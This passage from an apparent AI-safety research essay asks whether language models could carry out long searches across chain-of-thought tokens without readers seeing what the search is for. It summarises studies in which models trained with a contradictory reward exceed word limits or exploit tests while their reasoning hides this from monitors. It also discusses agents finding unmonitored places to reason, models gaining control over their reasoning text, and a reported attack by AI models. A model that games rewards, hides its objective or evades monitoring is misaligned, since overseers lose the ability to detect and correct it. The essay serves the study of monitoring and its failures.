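where $L$ measures how strongly each option favors its own continuation over the other's. If both do so by odds of 55 to 1, $L$ is 4, and a mixture that starts at 60% and 40% gives the first option 69% after one step, then 82%, 93% and 97%. If $L$ is below 2, which means odds below about 7 to 1, every mixture drifts toward equal shares instead, and the model loses track of which option was ahead. In the two models Backour measured, $L$ was mostly above 2.

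This second problem comes from turning the state into probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to models that feed the hidden state back as input. Those models have the bandwidth to track several search paths at once, but they have to learn to do so, and the fine-tuned Coconut models did not.

### Which searches the token channel slows

How much the token channel slows a search depends on how much each round has to send back to the first layer. A depth-first search follows one path until it fails and then returns to the last open choice, so each round has to send only the next move or a reference to an earlier point. Rounds are just as easy to write down when guessing a number from answers of "higher" or "lower", when looking for a bug by trying one fix after another, and in a best-first search, as long as its old scores stay valid. In the worked example, latent feedback would make such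 a search at most about three times as fast per position, unless its rounds could start in the lower layers.

The channel slows a search much more when each round changes many values that the next round needs. Planning in a Markov decision process, the earlier example of a problem with no known shortcut, often works this way. A standard method assigns each situation a value, then repeatedly updates it using the values of the situations that can follow. With 1,000 situations and 16 bits per value, one round produces 16,000 bits. Writing these down takes at least 960 tokens, while one hidden state of the full-bandwidth transformer could in principle hold them all. A hundred rounds would take almost 100,000 tokens in text, but perhaps only 100 positions with latent feedback. No experiment has yet come close to using a hidden state this fully.

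Breadth-first search falls in between. To record which of 100 points it has reached, a model needs about seven tokens with a perfect code, or up to 100 if it writes their names. It can often avoid writing this record by switching to depth-first search, which may take more rounds but needs only a short note in each round. The planning method is harder to replace because each value depends on others that change in the same round.

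## Whether a learned optimizer could search across tokens without being readable

In the searches described so far, people chose the problem and the goal. A trained model might also use search to pursue a goal that nobody chose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well against an objective represented inside the system. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that does this.

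Training is also an optimizer, since it searches for weights that do well on the training objective. The model's own objective may be different. Suppose a model is rewarded for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. It might learn to plan routes to doors or to red things, and either would earn full reward. The difference would appear only in a building with blue doors and red furniture.

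Whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Similarly, a model whose actions consistently lead to some result may be searching for ways to reach it or following a fixed habit, and only the search needs serial steps while the model is running.

### Search in training and search at run time

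Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when training would produce an optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has a budget of $P$ bits and must prepare the model for $N$ situations, each of which needs different behavior. It can spend $f(x)$ of the budget on giving the model the ability to do $x$ bits of search by itself, in whatever situation it meets. The rest of the budget goes into ready-made behavior and has to cover all $N$ situations. Each situation therefore gets

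$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

In an invented example with a budget of 1,000 bits and $f(x)=x^2$, the best choice for 10 situations is $x=5$, which gives each situation 97.5 bits from training and 5 from the model's own search. For 40 situations, it is $x=20$, which gives each 15 bits from training and 20 from search. More variety therefore favors models that search. Language models encounter an enormous variety of situations, but the formula exaggerates the effect for them because it assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another.

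Limits on running time have the opposite effect, because they favor rules of thumb learned during training. A transformer's fixed number of layers is one such limit. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the shallowest possible circuit for a problem can never be a learned optimizer. They expect search to be more likely in models that can save intermediate results and return to them, such as recurrent networks. An ordinary transformer can do this through its chain of thought, so if it learned to run long searches, we would expect it to run them through its text.

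### The argument that a long search would be visible

The argument that people could read a search carried out across tokens originally concerned models trained only to predict human text. In this argument, a single forward pass is like intuition and a chain of thought is like deliberate reasoning. Deceiving someone who can read the whole chain of thought takes planning, and the model would have to write any lengthy plan there. It could avoid this by writing in a way that people can't follow, but human text contains few examples to copy. The model would have to work out why and how to hide its plans, which also takes many steps, so people could see the attempt before it succeeded.

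This version made an exception for reinforcement learning, which could make the text harder to follow little by little, without the model ever planning it. Today's reasoning models all go through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues therefore make a weaker claim, that long reasoning has to use the chain of thought and that people can understand it by default. To conclude that a reader would notice a dangerous search, one needs four premises:

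- The model's aim requires a long search, in which each round depends on earlier ones.
- The model carries out this search while it is running.
- The search is too long for the hidden states alone, so some of its results pass through tokens.
- A reader can tell from those tokens what the model is searching for.

The architecture of an ordinary transformer guarantees that a long enough search passes through tokens. Latent feedback or loops that share a cache would remove this guarantee. The other premises depend on the task and on how the developer trained the model.

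### Aims that need only a short search

The 48-layer model in the worked search example could run only three rounds of search in one pass, but it could compare thousands of options in those rounds. That may be enough for a simple aim, such as choosing the more misleading of two answers.

A model can also run a new short search for every action. A chess program that looks three moves ahead can play a whole game without storing a plan, because the board records the results of its earlier moves. Similarly, an AI agent working on a computer leaves files and messages that record its progress. A reader could see every action without seeing any of the comparisons between options that led to it.

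Such an agent would miss a trap four moves ahead and would rarely accept a loss now for a larger gain later, so it would probably be bad at deceiving careful overseers over a long period. But it might need only a short search to find somewhere to reason that no monitor reads, and after that the limit on hidden steps would offer much less protection, even against long plans.

So far, AI agents have mostly done this kind of reasoning in readable text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI was not monitoring those models' chain of thought at the time, but it estimates that its monitoring would probably have caught the activity.

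### Habits that need no search

Reinforcement learning can try many kinds of behavior and store the successful ones in the weights. The model later acts on them without any search, just as a chess player who has memorized an opening doesn't have to work out the moves.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) show what this looks like in the reasoning text. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a reward that contradicted them. For example, the instructions set a word limit, but the contradictory reward went only to answers that exceeded it. The prompts never mentioned the reward.

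| Instruction | What the contradictory reward favored | Contradictory reward: outputs that did this | Matching reward: outputs that did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0% |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's | 93% to 100% | 0% |
| Write a program that passes all tests | Passing some tests but not all | 59% to 67% | 11% to 15% |

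A monitor model read the instructions and the chain of thought and judged whether the monitored model was pursuing some other aim. It flagged only 18% of the outputs that followed the contradictory reward. In the word-limit task, the models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. Training had probably already found the rewarded behavior, so the models didn't need to work it out in the chain of thought. The monitor didn't see the final outputs, where an overlong answer would have been obvious, but many harmful habits would be harder to recognize from the output.

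Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the reward. They gathered outputs from different stages of training, along with their rewards, and asked a language model to describe what the reward favored. They then added the description to the training prompts. The models being trained began to write openly about the reward, and monitorability scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

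A model that only follows such a habit is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It could still do harm, and a reader looking for signs of planning would find none. But a fixed habit works only in situations similar to those in training, so the model would have to search again to get past an unfamiliar obstacle.

### How training shapes the loop through tokens

Pretraining teaches a model how people continue a text, including how they use an intermediate result once they have written it down. Because the model always continues from the true text, pretraining doesn't teach it to use its own tokens as working memory. Developers often follow this with training on worked solutions, which also teaches the model to imitate supplied text.

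In reinforcement learning, the model continues from tokens it chose itself. Yan and Hewitt use a common method in which the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Each solution $s_i$ gets a reward, and its advantage $A_i$ is that reward minus the group's average. Training then changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(s_i)$$

Here $P_\theta(s_i)$ is the model's probability of writing the whole solution, the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per token. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75. Every token in a correct solution gets this weight, whether it carried an important result or added nothing.

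The formula gives no direct information about which other token would have been more useful to the next step, because sampling selects one entry from the vocabulary and there is no gradient from one entry to another. Training can therefore reinforce a better way of writing only after the model happens to sample it. Gradients still pass through attention, so the final reward can shape the hidden states that earlier positions compute for later ones.

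With latent feedback, gradients can also pass through the returned state. In the full-bandwidth transformer, for example, training can calculate how a small change in each of the 1,536 returned numbers would affect later predictions, and adjust all of them together. These adjustments need not correspond to any word. LIFT is a partial exception, because a teacher supplies its states during most of training.

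Redwood Research expects reinforcement learning on tokens, by contrast, to search mainly among ways of writing derived from pretraining. That is a reason to expect the writing to change more slowly, but it could still change. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, training on reasoning has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, though this could change as developers scale up reasoning training.

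Some pressures on the text are indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the chain of thought and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good may also change the reasoning. Developers can cause a similar problem if they use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. The flaws it misses remain, so over many training runs the behavior that survives may be the kind that doesn't show in the text.

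### Whether reasoning text has stayed readable

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of whether a monitor can predict things about a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. During two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and did not fall much afterward. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. In almost every test, a monitor did far better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

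The record since then is mixed. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier OpenAI models. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although the company describes the chain of thought as legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. A chain of thought can therefore stay legible while becoming less useful for monitoring.

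Some models have developed odd ways of writing. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* looks at DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalized long reasoning, and concludes that the models are imitating hurried human notes. As its chains of thought go on, DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates words. The abbreviations often save no tokens, which makes them poor evidence of a more efficient private language. "Dog" is one token, for example, while the model's "Dg" is two. One passage takes 92 tokens as the model wrote it and 89 with the words written out in full. Some of the Chinese in these models' reasoning also contains a mistake that people make when typing on a phonetic keyboard.

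This explanation doesn't fit o3, an older OpenAI model that wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." Some commenters on the post attribute most of this repetition to safety training that came after the main reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning had already caused a less dramatic change, in which ordinary words took on new meanings. Others reply that models from many other developers stay close to ordinary English, including some that probably had more reinforcement learning than o3.

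The disagreement is about whether reasoning stays readable when developers don't intervene. Readable reasoning may be the default, and o3's unreadable reasoning an accident, or other developers may have kept their models' reasoning readable by training the text directly. Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell, so comparing models can't settle whether reinforcement learning by itself makes reasoning unreadable.

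In a controlled experiment, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a length penalty to train GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. Another model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on how clear it was and how much of the necessary reasoning it included. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The rating stayed high, but the small drop shows that an ordinary length penalty can remove information a monitor needs.

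### Clear text that leaves out the purpose

Even a perfectly clear chain of thought may be a poor explanation of how the model reached its answer. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) imagine a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in that time. The board has to contain what the person needs to continue, but it need not contain the calculations that produced each word.

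They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes each number from all the earlier ones needs the first five to get 42, but a reader who sees those five written out doesn't learn the formula. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only every second one. Text can also, in principle, carry meaning that a reader misses.

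The whiteboard comparison understates how much can go unwritten, because a transformer's upper layers can read cached results from earlier positions, while the person at the board has only the written words.

When a model searches, its text could leave out the objective. In the worked example, the model needed to write down only the number of the option it chose in each round. A reader of those notes would know that the model was searching and could follow every choice, but would not see the scores or what they measured. The architecture forces the model to write down parts of a long search, but if the objective is in the weights, the model never has to write that down, however long the search becomes.

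*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) supports this distinction experimentally. It reports monitoring failures in cases where the model demonstrably needed its chain of thought to reach the answer, so the text could not have been just a justification for an answer the model already had. Monitoring can fail this way when the model needs the text for a long calculation but not for what the monitor is looking for. For example, a hint from the user might influence a decision within a single forward pass, while the calculation around it fills several pages.

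### Is readable text a sound basis for safety?

Levy and colleagues doubt that the same tokens can be both efficient memory and an accurate description of the computation. They want researchers to study how models use the tokens, instead of reading them as English. They also warn that orderly reasoning can make people trust an answer more than they should.

Korbak and colleagues agree that the chain of thought is incomplete, but reply that a monitor can be useful without seeing everything. A written plan to sabotage a project is good reason to stop a model, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, especially on tasks it could do without writing out its reasoning. Monitoring is therefore best justified when developers use it to catch problems and don't treat a clean record as proof of safety.

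This defense is weaker if a model can choose what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents the lack of such control as reassuring, but Astra has since shown much more control than earlier OpenAI models. Davies and Bearman report a slight increase in control for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and none for Gemini 4 Argon once Google DeepMind accounted for the length of the reasoning. A model would probably need this control to hide things deliberately, but a model that has it won't necessarily use it to hide anything.

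Anwar and colleagues offer a different reply, which is to train models to be easier to monitor. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output. Chain $z_i$ earns a reward for making its own output $o_i$ more probable than the chains do on average:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)}{\frac1n\sum_k\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so its own chain makes it almost three times as likely as average, and the reward is positive. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, reading a particular chain would not help predict the output, and the reward would be zero. A further term penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, which discourages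 it from giving old words new meanings.

In a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to exploit programming tests without revealing it in its reasoning, the method reduced the share of solutions that exploited the tests from 86% to 27% and raised the share of correct solutions from 11% to 49%. The monitor had caught 1.4% of the exploits before, and it caught 37% of those that remained, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions. On the shortened reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability for science questions and kept 80% of the token savings.

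So monitorability doesn't necessarily decline as training continues. But the monitor missed most of the remaining exploits. The reward also measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, so a model could earn it by stating which option it will choose without giving the real reason.

### What would reveal a hidden search

Evidence of a hidden search across tokens would have to show that the model was searching, that the search was too long for one forward pass, and that readers could not tell what its goal was. Yan and Hewitt's models concealed a goal but probably didn't need to search for ways to achieve it. The models that wrote out Countdown searches did search, but readers already knew the goal.

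An experimenter could train an ordinary transformer to solve planning problems for an objective that the prompts never mention. Testing it on new problems would rule out memorized solutions. If the model is searching, changing the value of one option early on should change the later choices that depend on it. To find the limit of a single pass, the experimenter would replace the model's text with filler and add rounds of search that each depend on the last until the model failed. Readers who didn't know the objective would then try to identify it, with and without access to the chain of thought.

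If the model could solve problems well beyond its single-pass limit, but its chain of thought didn't help readers identify the objective, that would be strong evidence that hidden search is possible. The paraphrase test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest would help explain how the search works. If the model could continue equally well from a paraphrase, the visible meaning would be enough to continue the search, and the text would omit only the search's purpose. If performance fell to the single-pass limit, the experimenter would also have to paraphrase the reasoning of a model with a known objective to rule out unfamiliar phrasing as the cause.

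The best evidence against hidden search would be repeated failure to produce it. Researchers would train models of different sizes under length penalties and pressure from monitors, and find that readers could still identify the objective of every search beyond the single-pass limit. Asking an existing model to hide its reasoning is a weaker test. Astra failed to hide long calculations during a programming task, but OpenAI had only instructed it to hide them, not trained it to. A model could also fail such a test on purpose, so the experimenter would need to reward successful concealment during training and check that the model was trying.
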